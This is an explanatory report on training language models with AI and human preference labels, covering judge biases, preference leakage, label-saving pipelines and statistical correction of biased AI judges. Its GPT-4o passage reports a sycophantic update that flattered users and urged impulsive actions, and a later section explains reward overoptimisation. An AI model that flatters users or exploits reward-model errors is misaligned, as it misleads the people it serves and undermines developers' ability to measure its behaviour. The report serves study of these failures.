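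Cheaper judges may bring old biases back. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. A typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per verdict. All eight decision models they tested had a position bias. Some also followed an invented majority opinion. Beyond the changes expected by chance, a note claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 of every 100 verdicts from Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 26 and 27 from two decision models built on it.

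### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure, because those answers may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. A Qwen judge gave 62% of its support to answers from Qwen models, while judges from the other three families gave them 54%, a difference of about 8 points. The difference was also about 8 points for Gemma and Yi, but only 3 for Llama. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, because it mainly measured which family wrote better answers.

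No judge in this experiment rated its own writing, so the preference extended to related models. Familiarity may explain part of this preference. On average, judges assigned tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although such an adjustment can't prove that familiarity is the cause.

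Newer models also favour their own or related models' answers in some tests. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, reports modest leniency towards related models when Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 act as judges. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such bias for three model families, so developers can't assume the bias is always present or the same size.

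The bias matters less for training than for comparing models. Saito and colleagues point out that in RLAIF both answers usually come from the same model, so neither gains from coming from a model related to the judge. But a judge that favours familiar wording could still prefer the more predictable answer, and training would then make the model's writing more predictable.

### Preference leakage

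An AI judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each model's answers, then had the three original models judge the copies against one another.

The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that average. The score is the mean of this relative difference for the two students.

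| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini, so leakage may depend on how much the two teachers' styles differ. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style, the score for one GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. Telling a judge to ignore authorship is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

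Using a related judge instead of the teacher itself reduces leakage but doesn't always eliminate it. The leakage score for GPT and Gemini was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% when they were from older series.

The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when the students copied the teachers' answers, but 5.2% when they learned from the teachers' preference labels through DPO. AI feedback therefore seems to cause less leakage than AI-written answers, at least for this pair of teachers. A 5% advantage could still decide a close comparison, so a developer should not use the model that supplied the training labels to audit the result.

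### Whether human labels are low in bias

People disagree about which answer is better. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, then excluded one researcher under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, with ties allowed. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.48. The best AI judge in Norman and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.51 with human experts on MT-Bench. Current AI judges may therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, although the two figures come from different material.

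Early RLHF projects reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%. If every pair had one right answer and each labeller made independent mistakes at a rate e, two labellers would disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. Agreement of 77% would then mean that each labeller was wrong about 13% of the time, and agreement of 63% about 25%. Some disagreement reflects legitimate differences in what people want, so the real error rate is lower.

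The real error rate could also be higher, because measuring agreement doesn't detect biases that labellers share. Two people who always choose the longer answer will agree every time. Saito and colleagues found that the people who labelled Anthropic's dataset tended to favour longer answers, though less strongly than GPT-4. Long wrong answers also misled NVIDIA's reward model trained on human comparisons in English. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting influenced both human and AI judges.

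Human preferences can also conflict with accuracy. In Tencent's experiment, evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's answers overall, although they found fewer of them satisfactory. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers that the company later decided it didn't want. The workers may have labelled carefully, giving their honest preference or following their instructions, and still moved the model away from its intended behaviour.

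If annotators secretly use chatbots, as Casper and colleagues warned, labels sold as human will also contain an AI judge's biases. Agreement between annotators might rise, because two people who consult the same chatbot are likely to get the same answer. A buyer who treats high agreement as a sign of quality could then think the labels had improved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from ordinary users contributed to one of the best-known failures of preference training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

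OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

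OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. An invented example shows how this could happen without a fault in the main signal. Suppose it scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while user ratings score it 2 points above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer ends up 0.4 points behind:

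0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

With weights of 60% and 40%, it ends up 0.2 points ahead:

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

Neither signal has changed its scores, but training now favours flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had not asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

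By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It then promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

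The company did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode is still strong evidence against treating human labels as low in bias without specifying what they are meant to measure. The ratings may have accurately recorded which answers users liked at the time, but they were a biased measure of what would serve those users well. The user test before release had the same weakness, so a larger test would probably have led to the same conclusion with more confidence.

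### Why training magnifies a bias

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the trained model. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of log(55/45), or about 0.2. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the developer sets β to 0.1, the fully trained model gives the longer answer about 88% of the time.

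Reinforcement learning also produces answers unlike those that people or AI judges originally compared. The model tries many answers and learns to favour those that the reward model scores highest. Some score well because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. As training continues, the easy improvements in quality run out, and more of the remaining gains in score come from the reward model's mistakes.

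A simple example produces the typical overoptimisation curve. Let d be the amount of detail that training has added to an answer. Suppose the answer's true quality is 4d − d², so some detail helps but too much does harm. If the reward model overrates detail by 2 points per unit, its score is 6d − d².

| Detail added (d) | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
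| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |

At first, the score and quality rise together, so the reward model appears to work well. Quality peaks at d = 2, but the score keeps rising until d = 3. A developer who watches only the score would train too long. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model could stop training nearer to the peak, but it would not correct the reward model's error.

Tencent's basic RLAIF experiment followed a similar pattern: the longer the model trained, the fewer of its answers were satisfactory.

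Random errors in labels can also cause overoptimisation. A reward model trained on too few noisy labels may learn by chance to associate a certain phrase with quality, and it will then overrate that phrase every time. More labels would probably correct this mistake, but they would reinforce a preference that the labellers share.

Checking only a judge's choices may miss biases that training can exploit. Lukassen and colleagues found that when they added a fake citation, swapped the answers, invented a majority opinion or changed the tone, the typical decision model kept the same verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on 19% to 24% of prompts. If a developer uses that probability as a reward, each of these shifts changes what the model being trained learns.

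### Which errors more labels can cure

More labels from the same source reduce random mistakes, including the accidental patterns that a reward model learns from a small dataset. They don't remove a preference for the second answer, a long answer or a flattering one. Developers can correct position bias by changing the labelling procedure. To correct other biases, they need a labeller who doesn't share them, or a way to estimate the bias from a small sample of human labels and subtract it.

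| Error | More labels from the same source | A different labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or random mistakes | Reduce it | Helps if more careful |
| Position bias | No effect | Helps, but asking in both orders is simpler |
| Preference for long or short answers | No effect | Helps only if the new labeller lacks the same preference |
| Preference for related models, including leakage | No effect | An unrelated judge or a person can help |
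| Users' preference for flattery | No effect | Testers who look for sycophancy can help |
| Mistakes that people and AI judges both miss | No effect | No effect |

A second AI judge may repeat the first one's mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and language models tended to err on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Adding more judges, even from different companies, would therefore do little to reduce errors on those prompts.

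Adding human raters may not help if the same confident explanation or convincing detail also impresses them. The developer then has to change the question or bring in outside evidence. Tencent's researchers did both by asking whether each answer was satisfactory and checking mathematics against known solutions. For advice, style and other matters without a known solution, a developer may have to track what happens after people use the answer, which takes longer than collecting another rating.

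## How few human labels a training pipeline can use

Human labels cost far more than AI labels, and collecting more of them does not remove every error, so researchers have tried to use fewer. Some start with a small set of human labels and use models to extend it to many more pairs. Others ask people to label only the comparisons that would be most useful for training. Papers on both methods report large savings, such as matching the results of a fully labelled dataset with 3.3% or 6% of its labels. Whether these methods save human judgement depends on who supplied the labels and who judged the trained model, and in some of these experiments a model did both.

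### Spreading a seed set through a model's own answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, have a language model label its own answers after training on a few thousand comparisons. They reuse the DPO equation, in which an answer's score depends on how much more probable training has made it. Their method, SPA, works as follows:

1. Train a model that can already follow instructions on 2,000 labelled comparisons, using DPO.
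2. Have the model write two answers to each of a set of new prompts.
3. Score each answer as β × log(present probability / probability before preference training), and label the higher-scoring answer as better.
4. Train the model on these new pairs with DPO, giving less weight to doubtful labels.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new prompts and the improved model.

Suppose training on the seed set made answer A about 20 times as probable as before and answer B about 2.7 times. The logarithms are about 3 and 1, so with β = 0.1 the score gap is 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2, which means a 55% preference for A. SPA labels A as better even if the model is more likely to write B, because the score measures only how much preference training changed each answer's probability. In one test, the second round raised the model's win rate from 11.9% to 19.6% with this score, but only to 12.4% when the researchers scored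 answers by their current probability alone.

Step 4 deals with mistakes in the model's own labels. SPA finds the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence and treats each as 90% certain instead of fully certain. The model in training is a further-trained version of the model that produced the labels, so it may share that model's mistakes. SPA therefore measures confidence with an imaginary model whose scores have moved further in the direction of training. If training has raised a token's raw score from 1 to 2, for example, the imaginary model might give it 2.5. This refinement raised the final win rate from 19.9% to 21.1%, so most of the improvement came from the simpler steps.

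The main experiment used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a seed set from UltraFeedback. Three rounds added 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4, the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, chose each model's answers over GPT-4's own.

| Version of Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback labels used | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
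| DPO on the seed set | 2,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO on the whole dataset (Zephyr) | About 60,000 | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| SPA, three rounds | 2,000 | 21.1% | 15.4% |

Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human preference data, but the labels come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 produced them. The experiment therefore shows how to use fewer GPT-4 labels. At Lambert's price of less than a cent per AI label, doing without 58,000 of them saves less than $580. GPT-4 also judged the results, so no person's preferences directly entered the training labels or the evaluation.

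SPA and Zephyr also differ in more than the number of labels, since SPA trained on fresh answers from its own model and Zephyr on a fixed set. Two further tests suggest that fresh answers alone were not enough. When an external reward model, trained on about 500,000 comparisons, labelled the new answers, the win rate was 9.5%, or 11.9% after correcting for length. A judge fine-tuned on the seed set did slightly worse. On MT-Bench, however, using the external reward model gave a score of 6.98 out of 10, against 6.94 for SPA.

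Much of SPA's advantage came with longer answers. After two rounds, its answers averaged 2,749 characters, compared with 901 before preference training and 1,552 for Zephyr. Correcting for length cuts SPA's lead over Zephyr from about 11 points to less than 4. Longer answers can also contain new mistakes. When asked who Larry Page is, the starting model correctly said that he graduated from the University of Michigan. The SPA model wrote several paragraphs and wrongly said that his first degree was from Stanford.

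The method helped other models less. Compared with DPO on the seed set alone, SPA raised the length-corrected win rate by 6.4 points for Mistral 7B, 2.1 for Phi-2, 1.1 for Phi-3 14B and 0.9 for Llama 3 8B. The last two had already been trained as chat models, so they may have had less to gain from the seed set.

A small seed of labels was enough for a large improvement, but tripling the seed from 2,000 labels still helped. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate was 10.4% with 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels, 12.4% with 1.7%, 16.2% with 3.3% and 18.5% with 10%.

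### A verified set that guides millions of AI labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI describe a pipeline, built with real human work, for training better reward models. They collected 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources, rather than generating new answers, and tried to find the ones with trustworthy labels.

People took part in the first stage, which had eight rounds. In outline, each round worked like this:

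1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants, and a guideline for judging the answers.
2. People check these descriptions and choose the better answer for a small set of pairs.
3. The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-checked ones.
4. For each human-checked pair, a program retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieves up to eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer, and fewer if the model chose correctly.
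5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their instructions. Their combined vote becomes the label.

If the reward model gives the correct answer a probability p above 50%, the program retrieves 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up. It retrieves four pairs when p is 60% and one when p is 90%. Each human label therefore guides AI labelling by showing where the reward model is weak and by giving the AI judges an example to follow.

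The second stage involved no people. The team trained one reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it alongside the best model from the first stage. One filter kept a public label if the human-trained model and either the first-stage model or the AI judges agreed with it. The final training set contained 26 million pairs. For an experimental version, the researchers also reversed labels among the 14 million discarded pairs and trained on those.

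Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or less than 2%, went through full human verification. The number may be much lower. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which would be less than 0.5% of the pairs. Neither estimate includes the older human labels in the public datasets, which the team put into the pool for the first stage.

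Each checked pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70, well below Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay, and language models checked many factual answers in advance. Annotators could also use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. A developer who pays specialists for equally careful work should expect to pay more.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. A similar 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs from an early version of the data also beat that earlier model, so the huge dataset was not essential for doing so.

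### What the human checking added

The researchers repeated the first stage without human labels to test whether the AI judges were sufficient on their own. The table gives the average reward-model scores after eight rounds.

| Treatment of the public comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| AI filtering | 74.2 |
| AI filtering, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 74.5 |
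| Human-guided filtering | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 83.0 |

Human guidance raised the score by 4.8 points with filtered data alone, and by 8.5 points when the researchers also added reversed labels. Reversing labels is a useful test of a filter because it helps only if most of the labels the filter rejects are wrong. Reversal added 4.0 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. In a later check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed.

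A smaller experiment on the first round shows that the benefit of human labels depended on the information, tools and procedure annotators were given. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, which could be chance, since the three groups of pairs in the experiment could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own. When annotators also saw the AI-written descriptions and guidelines, the score reached 72.1. With search engines, chatbots and the full checking procedure, it reached 74.2.

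Crediting the whole gain to human preferences would be misleading, because many annotators were checking facts or code with help from AI tools. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched 81% of the verified labels, AI judges alone matched 75%, and AI judges guided by human examples matched 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76%, 63% and 84%. These comparisons favour the guided judges somewhat, because the verified labels also came from people working with AI tools.

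The researchers also combined the votes of all the language models used for labelling. This panel averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, slightly above the 85.8 of their main reward model. The panel scored higher on JudgeBench, which tests correctness (87.8 against 80.0), but lower at matching the votes of Chatbot Arena users (75.7 against 77.3). So part of what the pipeline did was compress a slow, expensive panel of AI judges into a small model that can score answers quickly.

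Liu and colleagues attribute their success largely to human annotation and report that automatic filtering alone did not give satisfactory results. But they could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole dataset, and AI judges have improved since 2025. The 8.5-point advantage is therefore good evidence about their pipeline, but weaker evidence about how much human checking a pipeline built today would need.

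### From a better reward model to a better chat model

All these tests measure how well a reward model picks answers, which may not show how well it trains a chat model. Liu and colleagues found that as scores on RewardBench rose from about 80 to more than 90, even scores on newer reward-model tests didn't always follow. They sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

They therefore also used their reward models for reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks, including two versions of Arena Hard. AI judges grade the responses on all four.

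| Reward model used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new reward model clearly led to better results, and the earlier 8-billion-parameter one made Llama worse. But both earlier models learned from different, much smaller datasets. The researchers also did not use the reward model built without human guidance to train a chat model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement in chat came from human checking.

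They also tested the reward model on a private set of human judgements, where it agreed with people on 81.2% of comparisons, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. This is better evidence that the scores reflect human preferences, but they did not ask people to compare the finished chat models.

### Sending people the AI's probable mistakes

Skywork's pipeline uses human labels to find pairs for AI judges to label next. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead have an AI judge label everything first, and people then correct the labels that look most doubtful.

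The method has to spot doubtful labels without knowing the right ones. The researchers train a reward model on all the AI labels, then measure how far it scores the answer labeled better above the other. If most of the AI labels are right, the reward model learns their general pattern, and its scores tend to follow that pattern even when a label contradicts it. A small or negative gap therefore suggests that the label may be wrong, because the model barely favors the labeled answer, or favors the other one, despite being trained on that label.

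The table applies this idea to four invented pairs.

| Score gap in favour of the AI's choice | Treatment in the next round |
|---|---|
| +4 | Keep the AI label |
| +0.5 | Leave the pair out of training for now |
| −1 | Ask a person |
| −4 | Reverse the label without asking anyone |

RLTHF sorts all the pairs by score gap and sets the boundaries where the resulting curve bends sharply. It then trains a new reward model on the reliable-looking AI labels and the human corrections. It repeats each human label, typically four times, to keep the more numerous AI labels from outweighing the corrections. After a few rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset, and the researchers use the result for DPO.

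They tested the method on Anthropic-HH conversations and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o supplied the first labels. To concentrate the human effort, they ran the correction rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. The human labels amounted to 6% of the full Anthropic-HH dataset and 7% of TL;DR.

| Result | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
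| Final reward model's accuracy | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| Win rate of model trained on AI labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with the same number of human labels, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate with RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the win rates by comparing each trained model with the same fine-tuned starting model. On TL;DR, a gain of nearly 11 points in reward-model accuracy raised the trained model's win rate by only about 3 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that RLTHF beat the complete set of human labels because it left out noisy ones. But the differences are only 2.4 and 2.1 points, and a different judge might not reproduce them.

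Both the choice of pairs and the later handling of the labels mattered. In a separate test on Anthropic-HH, accuracy was 75.7% after five rounds with no human labels. Adding targeted human labels, but not repeating them or removing doubtful AI labels, raised it only to 75.8%. The full method, which did both, reached 87.7%. A few thousand corrections may therefore do very little if a developer simply mixes them into a large AI-labelled dataset.

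The reference labels used to score RLTHF's reward models were probably more consistent than ordinary single human judgements, perhaps because of filtering or another cleaning step. The highest agreement rate between labellers that early RLHF projects reported was 77%. Even at that rate, a model that always predicted the more popular answer would match at most about 87% of individual labels. RLTHF's reward models scored higher than that on both datasets.

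Less consistent labels could make the method much more expensive. The pairs that are hard for an AI judge may also divide people. If 55% of people prefer answer A, one person's label has a 45% chance of favouring B, and repeating that label four times in training would repeat the error. Taking the majority of five people's labels would still pick B about 41% of the time, and labelling 6% of the pairs five times each would cost as much as labelling 30% once.

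RLTHF has a more serious weakness when the AI judge's errors follow a pattern. Suppose the judge always prefers the longer summary. The reward model will learn this preference and assign high confidence to the affected labels, so RLTHF will keep them without human review. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the most confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 labels, which is enough to reveal that the judge has misinterpreted the task but not enough to reveal a modest bias. A developer also needs some human labels on randomly chosen pairs to detect and correct such biases.

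### Choosing informative comparisons during training

RLTHF starts with a fixed collection of answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind choose new answers for comparison while the model is learning. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm selects only one of the 120 possible pairs for labeling.

To choose a pair of answers, the researchers give their reward model 100 small scoring networks that start from different random settings. Each network estimates the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and the algorithm picks the pair on which the estimates vary most.

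| Pair | Estimated chance that people prefer the first answer | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C and D | 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 0.11 |

The networks all predict that people are evenly divided between A and B, so another label for that pair would add little information. They have not yet learned which of C and D people prefer. A single reward model could give both pairs a score gap of zero, which would hide this difference.

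In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", where a label chooses between two different answers.

After every 64 labels, the algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model, so the next answers come from the improved model. Models trained with earlier methods of this kind improved at first and later became much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to each training signal.

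The researchers used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open Google model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000. They estimate that earlier active methods reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of prompts.

Part of the tenfold saving came from using fresher data rather than from choosing better pairs. The ordinary method compared only answers from the starting model, while the new one compared answers from the model as it was updated. When the researchers updated the models continuously but chose pairs at random, the results were still much better than with ordinary RLHF. The findings therefore support using on-policy data as well as active selection.

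The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving, with a million labels being as effective as a billion. This prediction extrapolates from a fitted curve, and a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the experiment used, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold result.

In the experiment, a simulator, not people, labelled the comparisons. It was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It estimated the probability that a person would choose each answer, then drew a label at random according to those probabilities, which imitates some human disagreement. The simulator also calculated the win rates, so if it overrated long answers, a model that learned to write them would appear to improve. The tenfold saving doesn't count the human labels used to build the simulator.

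A trial with people would need a different labelling operation from the weekly deliveries described earlier, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, or about six years at one batch a week. A developer could keep a standing group of labellers who return each batch within minutes, or use larger batches and accept that some comparisons will be less informative.

To encourage variety, other researchers add a bonus to the training objective that leads the model to explore answers not well covered by its existing data. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), these bonuses are usually the same across tasks, but its method sets them from past comparisons. Such a bonus could help where the data are sparse, but a developer still has to ask the right people about the new answers.

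### What the savings say about new domains

| Method | Labels used | Who supplied them | Task | Evaluator | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 3.3% of UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | General chat | GPT-4 | Length-corrected win rate of 15.4%, against 11.8% with all labels |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Under 2% of the final dataset | People using AI tools | Scoring answers | Benchmarks with human, factual and AI-made labels | 83.0 with human guidance, against 74.5 without it, in an early version |
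| RLTHF | 6% of Anthropic-HH | Described as human | Dialogue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Win rate of 58.1%, against 55.7% with all labels |
| RLTHF | 7% of TL;DR | Described as human | Summaries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Win rate of 62.3%, against 60.2% with all labels |
| Active selection at Google DeepMind | Under 10% of the labels for ordinary RLHF | Simulator trained on human feedback | Varied requests | The same simulator | Equal win rate |

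People did not choose between the finished chat models' answers in any of these tests. Skywork provides the strongest evidence that human labels helped, but only for the reward model. The clearest improvements in trained chat models were measured by AI judges or a simulator. These results make it plausible that a developer can train a good model with far fewer human labels, but they do not establish what percentage of labels can safely be human.

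The share of human labels can also fall because the dataset grows, without saving any human work. Two thousand human labels are 3.3% of 60,000 pairs but 0.2% of a million. Reported percentages can leave out the human labels used to test the judge or choose the settings. For example, Xu and colleagues compared several sample sizes and stopping points by their accuracy on labelled test data, and the 6% and 7% do not include those test labels.

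Reductions in human labeling measured on familiar tasks may not carry over to a new domain. Information requests and coding made up 73% of Skywork's data, and more than 95% of the pairs were in English. In RLTHF, GPT-4o's labels matched about three-quarters of the reference labels before people corrected any. When an AI judge starts near chance, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on Tencent's multiple-choice questions, its labels give a reward model no reliable pattern for finding the mistakes.

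A developer entering such a domain could first buy human labels on a random sample to learn how often the AI judge is right. It could then add targeted labels in batches, test each new model on a separate human-labelled sample, and stop when more labels no longer help. This might take a few thousand labels for customer-service chat and far more for legal advice. None of these experiments measures how many labels are needed in a specialist field where the AI judge started with little relevant knowledge.

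## Correcting a biased AI judge with a small human sample

If people label a random sample of the pairs that an AI judge labels, a developer can estimate how much the judge's labels differ from people's on average and subtract that difference from the judge's overall results. The developer doesn't need to know whether length, tone or something else caused the bias. Survey statisticians have long used this idea, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from any machine-learning model.

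### How the bias cancels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new chat model's answers to an old model's. An AI judge labels N pairs of answers. People label another n pairs, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge labels those too. Let H be 1 if a person prefers the new model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let A be the same for the judge. The corrected win rate is

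average of A over the N pairs + average of (H − A) over the n pairs

Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 62% of the N pairs. In the 500 pairs that both people and the judge labelled, the judge prefers it 320 times (64%) and people prefer it 280 times (56%). The average difference, human minus judge, is −8 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 62% − 8% = 54%.

Let h be the true human win rate and a the judge's. Over many samples, the first average comes out at a and the second at h − a, so the bias cancels and their sum comes out at h, however large the bias is. This requires that the two sets of pairs come from the same distribution and that the judge has not learned from the n human labels.

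Removing the bias adds some uncertainty, because the developer has only estimated it. The variance of the corrected win rate is

Var(A)/N + Var(H − A)/n

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this. AI labels are cheap, so the developer can make the first term very small. The second term depends on the human sample. Using the n human labels alone would give a variance of Var(H)/n, so the correction helps only if the differences between people and the judge vary less than the human labels themselves.

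### Giving a weak judge less weight

The same formula can be rearranged as

average of H over the n pairs + (average of A over the N pairs − average of A over the n pairs)

In the example, the corrected figure is 56% + (62% − 64%) = 54%. The judge favoured the new model more often in the 500 pairs than in the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to suit the new model, so the correction lowers the human figure. But if the judge's verdicts have little to do with people's, the two AI averages may differ for reasons that don't affect people's verdicts, and a full adjustment adds noise.

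*PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the part in brackets by a weight λ. A weight of 0 ignores the AI labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example is 56% + 0.5 × (−2%) = 55%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the AI judge is biased. The two AI averages have the same expected value, so λ times their difference averages zero.

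When N is very large, the judge's overall rate is known almost exactly, and the remaining variance is Var(H − λA)/n. This is smallest when λ = Cov(H, A)/Var(A), where it equals

(1 − ρ²) × Var(H)/n

and ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. Compared with human labels alone, the best weighted correction is therefore like multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.5, 500 labels are worth 667. The gain has a ceiling unless the correlation is perfect, so a developer can't replace people by adding AI labels indefinitely.

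### What 500 human labels are worth

Suppose people prefer the new model in 55% of pairs, the judge prefers it in 62%, and the two disagree on 25% of pairs. The judge's figure is 7 points too high because it wrongly favours the new model in 16% of pairs and the old one in 9%.

| | Judge prefers new model | Judge prefers old model |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer new model | 46% | 9% |
| People prefer old model | 16% | 29% |

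The variance of the human labels is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The variance of H − A is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias, or 0.25 − 0.07² = 0.2451. The two are almost equal, so the unweighted correction gains almost nothing. The covariance of H and A is 0.46 − 0.55 × 0.62 = 0.119, so ρ² = 0.24, the best weight is about 0.5 and the gain is 1.32.

If the two disagree on only 10% of pairs but the win rates are the same, ρ² rises to 0.65 and the best weight to 0.82. The table shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision, assuming N is very large.

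| Method, with 500 human labels | 25% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 500 (±4.4 points) | 500 (±4.4 points) |
| Unweighted correction | 505 (±4.3 points) | 1,300 (±2.7 points) |
| Weighted correction | 660 (±3.8 points) | 1,410 (±2.6 points) |

Without correction, the AI win rate is 7 points too high whether the judge labels a thousand pairs or a million.

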